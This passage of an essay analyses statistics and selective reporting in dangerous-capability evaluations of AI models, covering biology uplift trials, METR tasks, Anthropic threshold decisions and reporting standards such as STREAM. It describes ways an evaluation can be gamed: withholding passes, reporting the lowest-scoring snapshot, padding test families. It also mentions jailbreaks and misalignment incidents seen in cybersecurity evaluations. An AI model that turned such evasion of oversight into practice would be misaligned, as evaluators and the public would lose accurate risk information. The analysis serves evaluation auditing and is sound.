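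Other results come from people's opinions. In a planning exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models. Seven of nine participants (95% interval 40% to 97%) said they could not have completed the task without the model. The Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that 13 of 16 participants said the same in one scenario (54% to 96%) and 14 of 16 in another (62% to 98%). The intervals overlap so much that they provide no evidence of a change between the two models. The figures also measure what participants believed, since nobody attempted the same tasks without a model.

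The crop exercise was also meant to test whether general biologists with a model could match specialists. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner's interpretation that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

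This comparison had too few teams to produce a significant difference. There are only ten ways to choose which two of five teams rank highest, so even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, the p-value would have been 0.1. The lack of a difference is the sign of danger here, because it would suggest that the generalists had caught up. Correcting for multiple tests would make a difference even harder to find, and so make that conclusion easier to reach.

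Evaluations of AI research ability raise a similar problem. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. A first success is more surprising the more often other models have failed. Suppose earlier models had made 100 attempts at one of these tasks without success, and the new model succeeds on its only attempt. If it were no better than the others, the single success would be equally likely to fall on any of the 101 attempts, so the p-value is 1/101 ≈ 0.01. The Bonferroni cutoff for 38 tasks is 0.0013, so the result would not survive the correction. METR would need 759 earlier failures on that task to meet the cutoff, and reading the transcript of the successful attempt would be a much quicker check.

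Anthropic gave METR (2026) Mythos 5.1's scores on 212 benchmarks. If METR had tested each score against a danger threshold at the 5% level, it could have expected up to about eleven false alarms from a harmless model. Instead, it combined the scores with what it knew about earlier models, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic staff member, and a few tests of its own. An assessment like this produces no list of rejected null hypotheses to correct, but METR could still give too much weight to the most striking of the 212 scores.

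### The uplift trials of 2025 and 2026

Uplift trials are better suited to a correction because they compare randomly assigned groups. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight biology benchmarks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but did worse than the models alone.

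A reader can recover an approximate p-value from an interval like this. Ratios behave more regularly on a logarithmic scale, where a 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. The standard error is therefore

ln(6.87/2.63) / 3.92 ≈ 0.245,

and the effect is ln(4.16)/0.245 ≈ 5.8 standard errors above zero. The one-sided p-value is about 3 in a billion, so the result would survive a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

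Laboratory work gave a much weaker result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks from a viral genetics workflow. Across the tasks, participants with language models did 1.42 times as well as those without, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. By the same calculation, the p-value is about 0.14. CSIS also notes that the trial found no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

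This result is not statistically significant even before correction, and it doesn't justify clearing the models. The interval extends to 2.62, so an evaluator who could tolerate at most a doubling of success could not clear them. If the true effect were 1.42, a trial would need about 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level. The models also date from mid-2025 and are far behind those available now.

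Both teams combined results from several tasks into one overall figure, as Marcus wanted OpenAI to do with GPT-4, so neither figure needs a correction if the researchers chose it in advance. If Zhang and colleagues had instead looked for a significant effect on any one of the eight benchmarks, they would have needed a p-value of 0.00625 or lower under the Bonferroni correction.

Trials with experts have been smaller. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial with 33 biologists with PhD-level training. Those with a model averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. If the standard deviation was 0.2 and the participants were in two nearly equal groups, the p-value would be about 0.0003. With three equal groups, comparing two of them would give about 0.002. Even the best plans were not fully viable,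 so a highly statistically significant uplift can still fall short of a dangerous capability.

In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic found that experts with the model did 1.97 times as well on a virus-related planning task as those with only the internet. Readers can't calculate a p-value from that ratio alone, because it could come from a large, consistent effect or from a few unusual participants.

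At the other extreme, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten novices on a routine laboratory task and found no significant difference. If five people had the model and five did not, the smallest possible p-value for a comparison of success rates would be 1/252 ≈ 0.004, reached only if everyone with the model succeeded and everyone else failed. A single failure among those with the model would raise it to 0.024. Almost any correction would make a positive result very unlikely in a trial this small.

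| Trial | Participants | Effect of model access | 95% interval | Approximate one-sided p-value | Below 0.005? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices, eight benchmarks | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.000000003 | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory tasks | 1.42 times as successful | 0.74 to 2.62 | 0.14 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 33 experts, written plans | 0.64 against 0.37 | Not available | 0.0003 to 0.002, if the standard deviation is 0.2 | Probably |
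| Claude Opus 4.5 | Experts, planning task | 1.97 times the score | Not available | Can't be calculated | Unknown |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices, laboratory task | Not significant | Not available | Above 0.05 | No |

The last column uses a significance level of 0.005, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends for new causal claims from trials like these. This is the same as a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The paper also recommends treating multiple outcomes appropriately and emphasizing effect sizes and their confidence intervals.

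The stricter level would make sense for a claim that AI improves people's work in general. For a warning about biological weapons, it has the drawback described in the GPT-4 example, because a trial like Hong and colleagues', with an effect of 1.42, would need about 1,500 participants instead of 800. Their interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is more useful to a safety evaluator than "not significant" at either level, because it shows how large an effect the trial failed to rule out.

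### What developers do with the results

Anthropic has two main thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the first threshold. It treats the model as if it does, mainly because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models it treated the same way. The safeguards include automatic filters on conversations and controls on who can get exemptions from them. If a correction had removed both long virology passes, Anthropic would still have had the Virology Capabilities Test and the comparison with earlier models as reasons for caution. Under its general policy,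 Anthropic may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place.

Anthropic cleared Mythos 5.1 on the second threshold despite three passes. The model crossed the first line on both RNA scores and the line on the virus-shell test. Anthropic regards these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a decision. Its experts found that the model seldom produced new ideas, accepted weak plans, and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and Anthropic concluded that it couldn't replace a leading specialist. A correction that removed all three passes would only have made the clearance easier to justify.

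Anthropic also used broader biological safeguards for Mythos 5.1 than it had for weaker models, although it had cleared the model on the second threshold. It did the same a few weeks later, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The added safeguards reduce the harm if the clearance is wrong, and they burden the developer much less than holding back the model would. A developer that can add them has less need to decide exactly how significant each pass is.

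A correction would not have applied to the conclusions about automated AI research. Anthropic didn't run its earlier automated tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of how fast its research was progressing. METR's conclusions about other models also rested partly on judgment. METR couldn't set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with its 38 tasks, but thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but considered full automation unlikely.

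Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card, calls such decisions "ultimately a function of vibes" and disputes Anthropic's decision on automated research. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the second biological threshold, but reasonably asks what higher score would have changed that verdict. Graders estimated that reproducing the Mythos 5.2 teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A reader can't tell whether 30 days, or a feasibility score of 5, would have been enough to change the verdict.

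Evidence from outside the tests can also change a decision. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. No correction to a suite of capability tests would have affected that change.

Correcting Anthropic's passes would not clearly have changed any of these decisions. In the 2024 GPT-4 study, the correction did change a statistical verdict, but the model was already public. Correction would matter more if a developer had promised to withhold a model after any single pass. Under that rule, the 0.81 on the first virology task would have been enough to stop the release of Mythos 5.1, and people would have argued about every attempt behind that score.

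A statistical standard for clearances would have more effect. Anthropic often compares a new model with its predecessor, and a small sample can easily miss a real increase in risk. For harmful outputs, for example, Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

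Expert ratings give even less assurance. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two gave ratings equivalent to 3 and one gave 0. If the three were a random sample of qualified experts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all such experts who would give a 4 would be 63%. Lowering that bound to 10% would take 29 experts, none of whom gave a 4. Anthropic might not find that many in a field with only a few leading specialists.

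## Tests that are run but not reported

Readers can recalculate the biology results for Claude Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic published the four thresholds the model did not cross as well as the six it did. Every correction depends on knowing about the tests that had the opposite result, and the developer usually decides whether to disclose them. Selective reporting means publishing only some of the tests, chosen after seeing the results, and it can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

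### What a missing test does to a p-value

Suppose a developer publishes a test only if its p-value is 0.05 or less. A harmless model's p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the published ones spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. The chance that a published p-value is 0.004 or less is therefore

0.004 / 0.05 = 0.08.

If 20 tests were run, counting those not reported, a Bonferroni correction raises a published p-value of 0.004 to 0.08, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. A published p-value must be 0.0025 or less to remain significant after the correction. A one-sided test with an 80% chance of reaching 0.05 has only a 37% chance of reaching 0.0025.

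Leaving tests unreported can reduce the number of results that survive correction, as the ten p-values used earlier to compare corrections show. Six were below 0.05. If only those six are published, and readers know the publication rule but not the number of tests, they have to multiply each one by 20, which turns 0.001 into 0.02 and 0.004 into 0.08. Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 then keeps none of them, because the smallest would have to be 0.0083 or less. When all ten p-values are reported, the same method keeps four.

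The developer could solve the problem by reporting how many tests it left out. Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 never rejects a null hypothesis whose p-value is above 0.05, so readers don't need the four missing p-values. If they know that four are missing, they can apply the cutoffs for ten tests to the reported p-values and get the right answer. The same is true of Bonferroni and Holm, but not of Storey and Tibshirani's q-values, which also depend on the large p-values. The count has to include tests that the developer abandoned but would have published if they had come out differently.

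No comparable correction works when a developer withholds the passes, because a correction can only remove passes from a list. If the developer publishes just the four largest of the ten p-values, the model has no passes under any method. The absence of passes wouldn't look suspicious either, since a harmless model has a 63% chance of passing none of forty ten-attempt tasks.

Selection can also happen within a single task. A model with a 5% success rate has a 4.8% chance of failing all 59 attempts, the result required to clear it at that limit. If the developer runs twenty series of 59 attempts and publishes only the one with the fewest successes, the chance that the published series has none is 63%.

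Dropping attempts has a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds on three of 62 attempts, and the developer excludes those three as invalid. The remaining 59 failures give an upper bound of 5% on the success rate, while all 62 attempts give about 12%. The exclusions may be justified, for example if the model copied a leaked answer, but readers need to know how many attempts were excluded and why. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that evaluators count and categorize every failed, timed-out or malformed output.

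### Intervals for the results that stood out

Selective reporting also distorts confidence intervals, which some statisticians prefer to p-values. Suppose an uplift trial measures forty outcomes and the model has no effect on any of them. On average, two of the forty 95% intervals will exclude zero. If the developer reports only those two, none of the reported intervals will contain the true effect.

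Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005) called the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value the false coverage rate, counting it as zero when there are no intervals to report. Their remedy is to widen the intervals according to how selective the researcher was. If the researcher selects R results out of m and tolerates a false coverage rate of q, each interval should have a confidence level of

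1 − R × q/m.

For five results out of forty, with q at 0.05, the confidence level is 99.4%, and the intervals are about 40% wider than usual. For the two false results in the trial above, the level is 99.75%, and most intervals that wide would include zero again. As with p-values, readers can make the adjustment themselves if they know m.

Published estimates are also too large on average, because a result is more likely to stand out when luck has exaggerated it. In a trial like OpenAI's GPT-4 study, with 25 people per arm and a true effect of 0.7 standard deviations, the published estimates average 0.80 if the developer publishes the effect only when its p-value is 0.05 or less. They average 1.05 if it publishes only when the effect survives a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests. A strict correction therefore makes the exaggeration worse if the developer also uses it to decide what to publish.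 A follow-up trial that found the true effect of 0.7 could then be mistaken for evidence that the danger had shrunk.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against using a test set to choose the best system and then reporting that system's unadjusted interval from the same set. It recommends keeping a final sealed test set for confirmation. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could keep a sealed set of automated questions, but could seldom do the equivalent for an uplift trial.

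### Padding the family

Even a complete list of tests can mislead if the developer chooses what goes on it. With a false-success rate of 1%, two successes in ten attempts have a p-value of 0.0043. If this is the only small p-value among 11 tests, it remains significant under Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, because it is below the cutoff of 0.05/11, or 0.0045. If the developer adds a twelfth task that the model has no chance of completing, the cutoff falls to 0.0042 and the result is no longer significant, even though the model and its record on the original task haven't changed.

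It would be hard to prove that someone had done this on purpose, because evaluators have a good reason to include tasks that no current model can do. Without them, the suite would soon be too easy.

Adding easy tasks has the opposite effect under Benjamini–Hochberg. In a family of forty, a lone low p-value of 0.0043 is well above its cutoff of 0.00125. With three extra tasks that every modern model completes, it moves to rank four of 43, where the cutoff is 0.0047, and becomes significant. Under Holm's procedure, adding hopeless tasks still makes the test stricter, but adding these easy ones doesn't change the result. The procedure rejects the three easy null hypotheses first and then compares the next p-value with 0.05/40, as it would have without them.

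Padding can also weaken corrections for clearances. Suppose a model is tested on forty tasks and has a clean record on ten of them, failing all 72 attempts at each. To publish those ten as cleared with a false discovery rate of 5%, the developer needs 86 clean attempts on each. If it adds twenty hopeless tasks and runs 72 attempts on each, thirty of the sixty tasks are clean, and 72 attempts per task are now enough. Adding hopeless tasks therefore helps a developer that wants its model to look safe, both by hiding doubtful passes and by making clearances easier.

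One defense is to divide the 5% error budget among threat areas before testing. If biology gets 2.5 percentage points and has ten tasks, the Bonferroni cutoff for each task is 0.0025, however many hacking tasks the developer adds. Adding biology tasks would still lower that cutoff, so the task list has to be final before the results come in. Ideally, someone other than the developer would write it.

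### One task, one suite or a year of releases

Honest evaluators also disagree about how large the family of tests should be. The next table uses the ten-attempt task with a 5% false-success rate and a capable model that succeeds on 40% of attempts.

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni cutoff | Successes needed out of ten | Chance of detecting the capable model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One task | 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 83% |
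| One threat area | 10 | 0.005 | 4 | 62% |
| The whole suite | 40 | 0.00125 | 4 | 62% |
| The suite, run on five snapshots of the model | 200 | 0.00025 | 5 | 37% |
| Ten such releases in a year | 2,000 | 0.000025 | 6 | 17% |

Treating one threat area as the family makes sense if passing a biology test leads only to biology safeguards. The whole suite is the right family if any pass would stop the release. In this example both require four successes, so the choice makes no difference.

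Adding snapshots from different stages of training makes a larger difference. If the developer would act on a pass by any snapshot, all 200 tests belong in the family. But snapshots of one model share most of their abilities and errors, so the Bonferroni correction is much too strict for them. A joint estimate would make use of this similarity.

The developer can also use snapshots to make the model look safer by releasing the one with the lowest score. Suppose five snapshots each take a 100-question test, and each would answer half of all such questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the five scores will average about 44%. A reader who sees only that score will, on average, underestimate the model's accuracy by about six percentage points.

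McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that partly addresses this problem. They ask developers to specify which model versions they tested and whether any was identical to the released model. If none was, they ask developers to estimate how much the capabilities differ.

A year of releases seems too large a family for a release decision. Companies decide on releases one model at a time, and it's hard to see why a model should need six successes instead of four because other companies also released models that year. An institute might still want to limit its false alarms over a year, but it can't use Benjamini–Hochberg in the ordinary way, because it would have to wait for December's p-values before judging January's.

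Statisticians have developed methods for a continuing stream of tests. In one, from Javanmard and Montanari's *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), the tester sets in advance a series of shrinking cutoffs that add up to 0.05. At each test, the tester multiplies the scheduled cutoff by one plus the number of rejections so far. If the scheduled cutoffs are inversely proportional to the square of the test's position, the first is 0.030 and the tenth is 0.0003. Three rejections among the first nine tests would raise the tenth cutoff to 0.0012.

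This would be an odd way to judge new models, because the cutoffs get stricter over time unless enough earlier models have passed, while the models get more capable. An institute could also get a looser cutoff for a test by running it early. I would rather give each release its own error budget and accept that the yearly number of false alarms will grow with the number of releases. The institute can publish that number and let people decide whether it is too high.

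### Looking capable and looking safe

A developer benefits from high scores when it sells a model and from low scores when it argues that the model is safe. Both motives apply to some tests. For example, skill at finding software flaws attracts security customers, but it also brings a model closer to a danger threshold. Before correcting for missing tests, a reader has to guess which results the developer would have preferred to hide.

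The best-known evidence of selective reporting comes from a setting where developers want their models to look capable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes in blind comparisons. Some developers could test several private variants and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

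If 27 variants are equally good, the best score will be about two standard errors above their true level. The variants were probably not equally good, so some of the winner's lead may have been real. But readers who saw only the winning score could not tell how much selection had raised it, and an ordinary confidence interval around that score would have been too optimistic.

A developer could use the same method on a dangerous-capability test by picking the lowest score instead of the highest. If 27 variants each had a long-run accuracy of 50%, the lowest of their scores on a 100-question test would average about 40%. A developer with a danger threshold of 45% could then release the lowest-scoring variant and say that it scored well below the threshold.

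That calculation shows what could happen, but the Chatbot Arena findings don't show that it has happened in dangerous-capability testing. McCaslin and colleagues write only that similar concerns might arise in future safety testing. The findings do show that companies will select among private results when a testing platform allows it and the reward is large. Developers have more room to do this with dangerous-capability tests because they often run the tests themselves.

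McCaslin and colleagues also describe a practice closer to safety testing, in which a developer reports results only for a model with its safeguards on. Such a model refuses many dangerous questions, so it may seem less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards). But removing the safeguards doesn't always raise the score. On two chemical and biological evaluations, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards on. A developer can't know in advance which version will show more capability, so it should test and report both.

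Companies in other industries have concealed worse. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. These cases are reasons to want rules, but they are weak evidence about what AI developers are doing now. Anthropic published six threshold crossings for Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI volunteered the footnote that Gary Marcus used to criticize its GPT-4 study. These disclosures don't prove that nothing else is missing, but a company determined to hide every awkward result would be unlikely to have made them.

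### One OpenAI hypothesis, three p-values

OpenAI has also published an unusually complete record of how one of its results changed. In the study that set a bound on new kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues tested how well simulated conversations predict the rates of known kinds. They preregistered two hypotheses for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The primary hypothesis was that simulation would predict better than assuming that each rate would be the same as for the previous model. The secondary hypothesis was that it would predict better than Challenging Prompts, an older set of tests built from conversations in which models had misbehaved.

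The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day.

After they had looked, the researchers found two mistakes in the data. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts, which made that method look weaker than it was. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. Both mistakes favored OpenAI's simulation, and the researchers corrected them.

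| Version | Had the team seen the outcomes? | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 6 forecasts | No | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| April 20 forecasts | No | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | Yes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The second comparison covers only nine categories of misbehavior. For each category, the researchers calculated how much better or worse the simulation's forecast was than the other method's. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favor one as the other. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign signs to the nine differences, and the p-value is the share of them that favor simulation at least as much as the real data do. The three p-values are 69/512, 3/512 and 24/512.

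If OpenAI had published only the April result, readers would have seen a p-value of 0.006 from a test preregistered without knowledge of the outcomes. The result would have remained significant even after a Bonferroni correction for both hypotheses in all three versions (6 × 3/512 = 0.035). But part of it came from the miscalculated Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting for multiple tests cannot detect that kind of error.

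Williams and colleagues rightly write that the final p-value of 0.047 "should not be described as confirmatory". It is just below 0.05, and a correction for two hypotheses would lower the cutoff to 0.025. In many drug trials, researchers are not allowed to claim success on a secondary hypothesis if the primary one fails, and here the primary one had a p-value of 0.66. The evidence that simulation beats Challenging Prompts is suggestive at most.

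The study's headline comparison also depends on which results are included. When a misbehavior's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Of the 13 larger changes, simulation alone correctly predicted five, and Challenging Prompts alone predicted none. A sign test on those five gives a p-value of 1/32, or 0.03. Of all 27 changes, simulation alone predicted six correctly and Challenging Prompts alone predicted two, which gives a p-value of 0.14. Both p-values are probably too small, because the same categories recur from one model to the next. Also, three of the changes that only simulation predicted were in extremism, where Challenging Prompts recorded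 no failures by any model and so could not predict a change.

There is a good argument for ignoring small changes, because they matter less and are harder to predict. Williams and colleagues published every row, so readers can decide for themselves whether to ignore them.

### What the standards ask for

Several of the 28 criteria in McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM cover information needed to correct for multiple testing. Under these criteria, developers should report how many questions they used and, if they used only part of a test, how they chose that part. They should also report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and whether they set the danger thresholds before or after testing.

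The most useful question for detecting withheld passes is whether the report includes the highest score the model reached under any condition. A developer can leave out a worrying score without saying anything false, unless it has to answer that question.

However, none of the standard's 28 criteria requires a list of every test run or a correction for multiple tests. Reviewers grade the evaluations in a report one by one, so a developer doesn't lose points for leaving one out entirely. Omitting a badly documented evaluation may even make the report look better.

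McCaslin and colleagues nearly fill this gap in one of their own examples, in which a fictional developer says it also tested 12 threat scenarios that it can't describe for security reasons. Requiring every report to include such a count would take developers almost no effort.

STREAM is stronger on preregistration. It asks developers to state what results would have led them to a higher risk rating, and whether they recorded this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In another fictional example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise the rating if at least three of five conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model would get the higher rating about 0.1% of the time. Under the same rule, a dangerous model that meets each condition 80% of the time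 would get the higher rating 94% of the time. The false-alarm rate will be higher if false alarms tend to occur together. A rule like this accounts for the multiple tests without a separate correction, because the developer has fixed in advance how to combine them.

Preregistration shouldn't stop evaluators from acting on an unexpected danger. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to change their interpretation when new factors come to light, as long as they disclose the change. Evaluators can report an unplanned pass, labeled as unplanned, and then repeat the test.

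The US government's guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and was still a draft in early 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. The draft also treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Results for individual questions would let readers calculate their own p-values and choose their own correction, but only for the tests that the evaluator publishes.

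The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators who refine their prompts or grading rules while preparing a test should document each version, the reason for the change, and its effect on the results. If the evaluators tried twenty prompts and kept the best, readers can use this record to account for the selection.

The Network notes that Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducing a test can reveal that a pass was luck, but others can't reproduce a test they don't know about. McCaslin and colleagues also mention a checklist for rigorous evaluations by Paskov, Byun and colleagues at the research organization RAND. The checklist includes preregistering the analysis.

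American state laws deal mostly with what developers publish about their overall approach. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and of the results, when they release a new frontier model. A summary of results is not enough for a correction unless it includes the number of tests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires published safety frameworks. Because a developer writes its framework before testing a particular model, the framework would be a good place to name the tests, the thresholds and the family.

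*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, which comes from a field with much lower stakes, recommends that evaluators preregister their main measures, use a family-wise method such as Holm's for confirmatory comparisons, and control the false discovery rate only for results labelled exploratory. Safety evaluators could adopt the same division, but if a model passes an exploratory test, they should not dismiss the result because it is not significant after correction, since it may be the first sign of a real danger.

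### What can stay secret

Developers have good reasons to keep some results private. A transcript of a successful biology task could help an attacker, and published questions may end up in the training data of later models. Even a list of the tests a model passed can be risky if attackers could use it to identify the pathogen the model performs best on.

These reasons apply to the content of the tests much more than to their number. A developer could report that it ran forty biology tests, that seven produced passes, and that it is withholding the details of three. Attackers would learn very little from this, but readers would know how many tests to correct for and how many passes they can't see.

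McCaslin and colleagues recommend disclosing the details to an independent party, such as a government institute. The developer can leave sensitive information out of its public report if it confirms that it has shared the information with this party, which then provides a statement about it. An auditor with the full list of tests could also apply the correction and publish only the outcome.

An auditor's statement is only as complete as the material the developer hands over, so the auditor needs some independent record of what the developer ran. This could be computing logs, since a large evaluation leaves traces that are hard to remove, or a test plan registered in advance. The developer can keep the plan secret by publishing only a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can calculate from the plan but that doesn't reveal its contents. The auditor later checks that the plan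 matches the code. A developer could cheat by registering twenty plans and revealing the most convenient one, so the registry has to show how many plans each developer has filed.

The auditor could also repeat some of the tests. Suppose a developer has hidden passes on four of forty automated tasks. If the auditor picks ten of the forty at random and runs them again, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the four will be among them. If the model passes it again, the developer would have to explain why its report left that pass out. Uplift trials are too slow and expensive to repeat as a spot check, so the auditor would have to see the plan for those before the first participant arrived.
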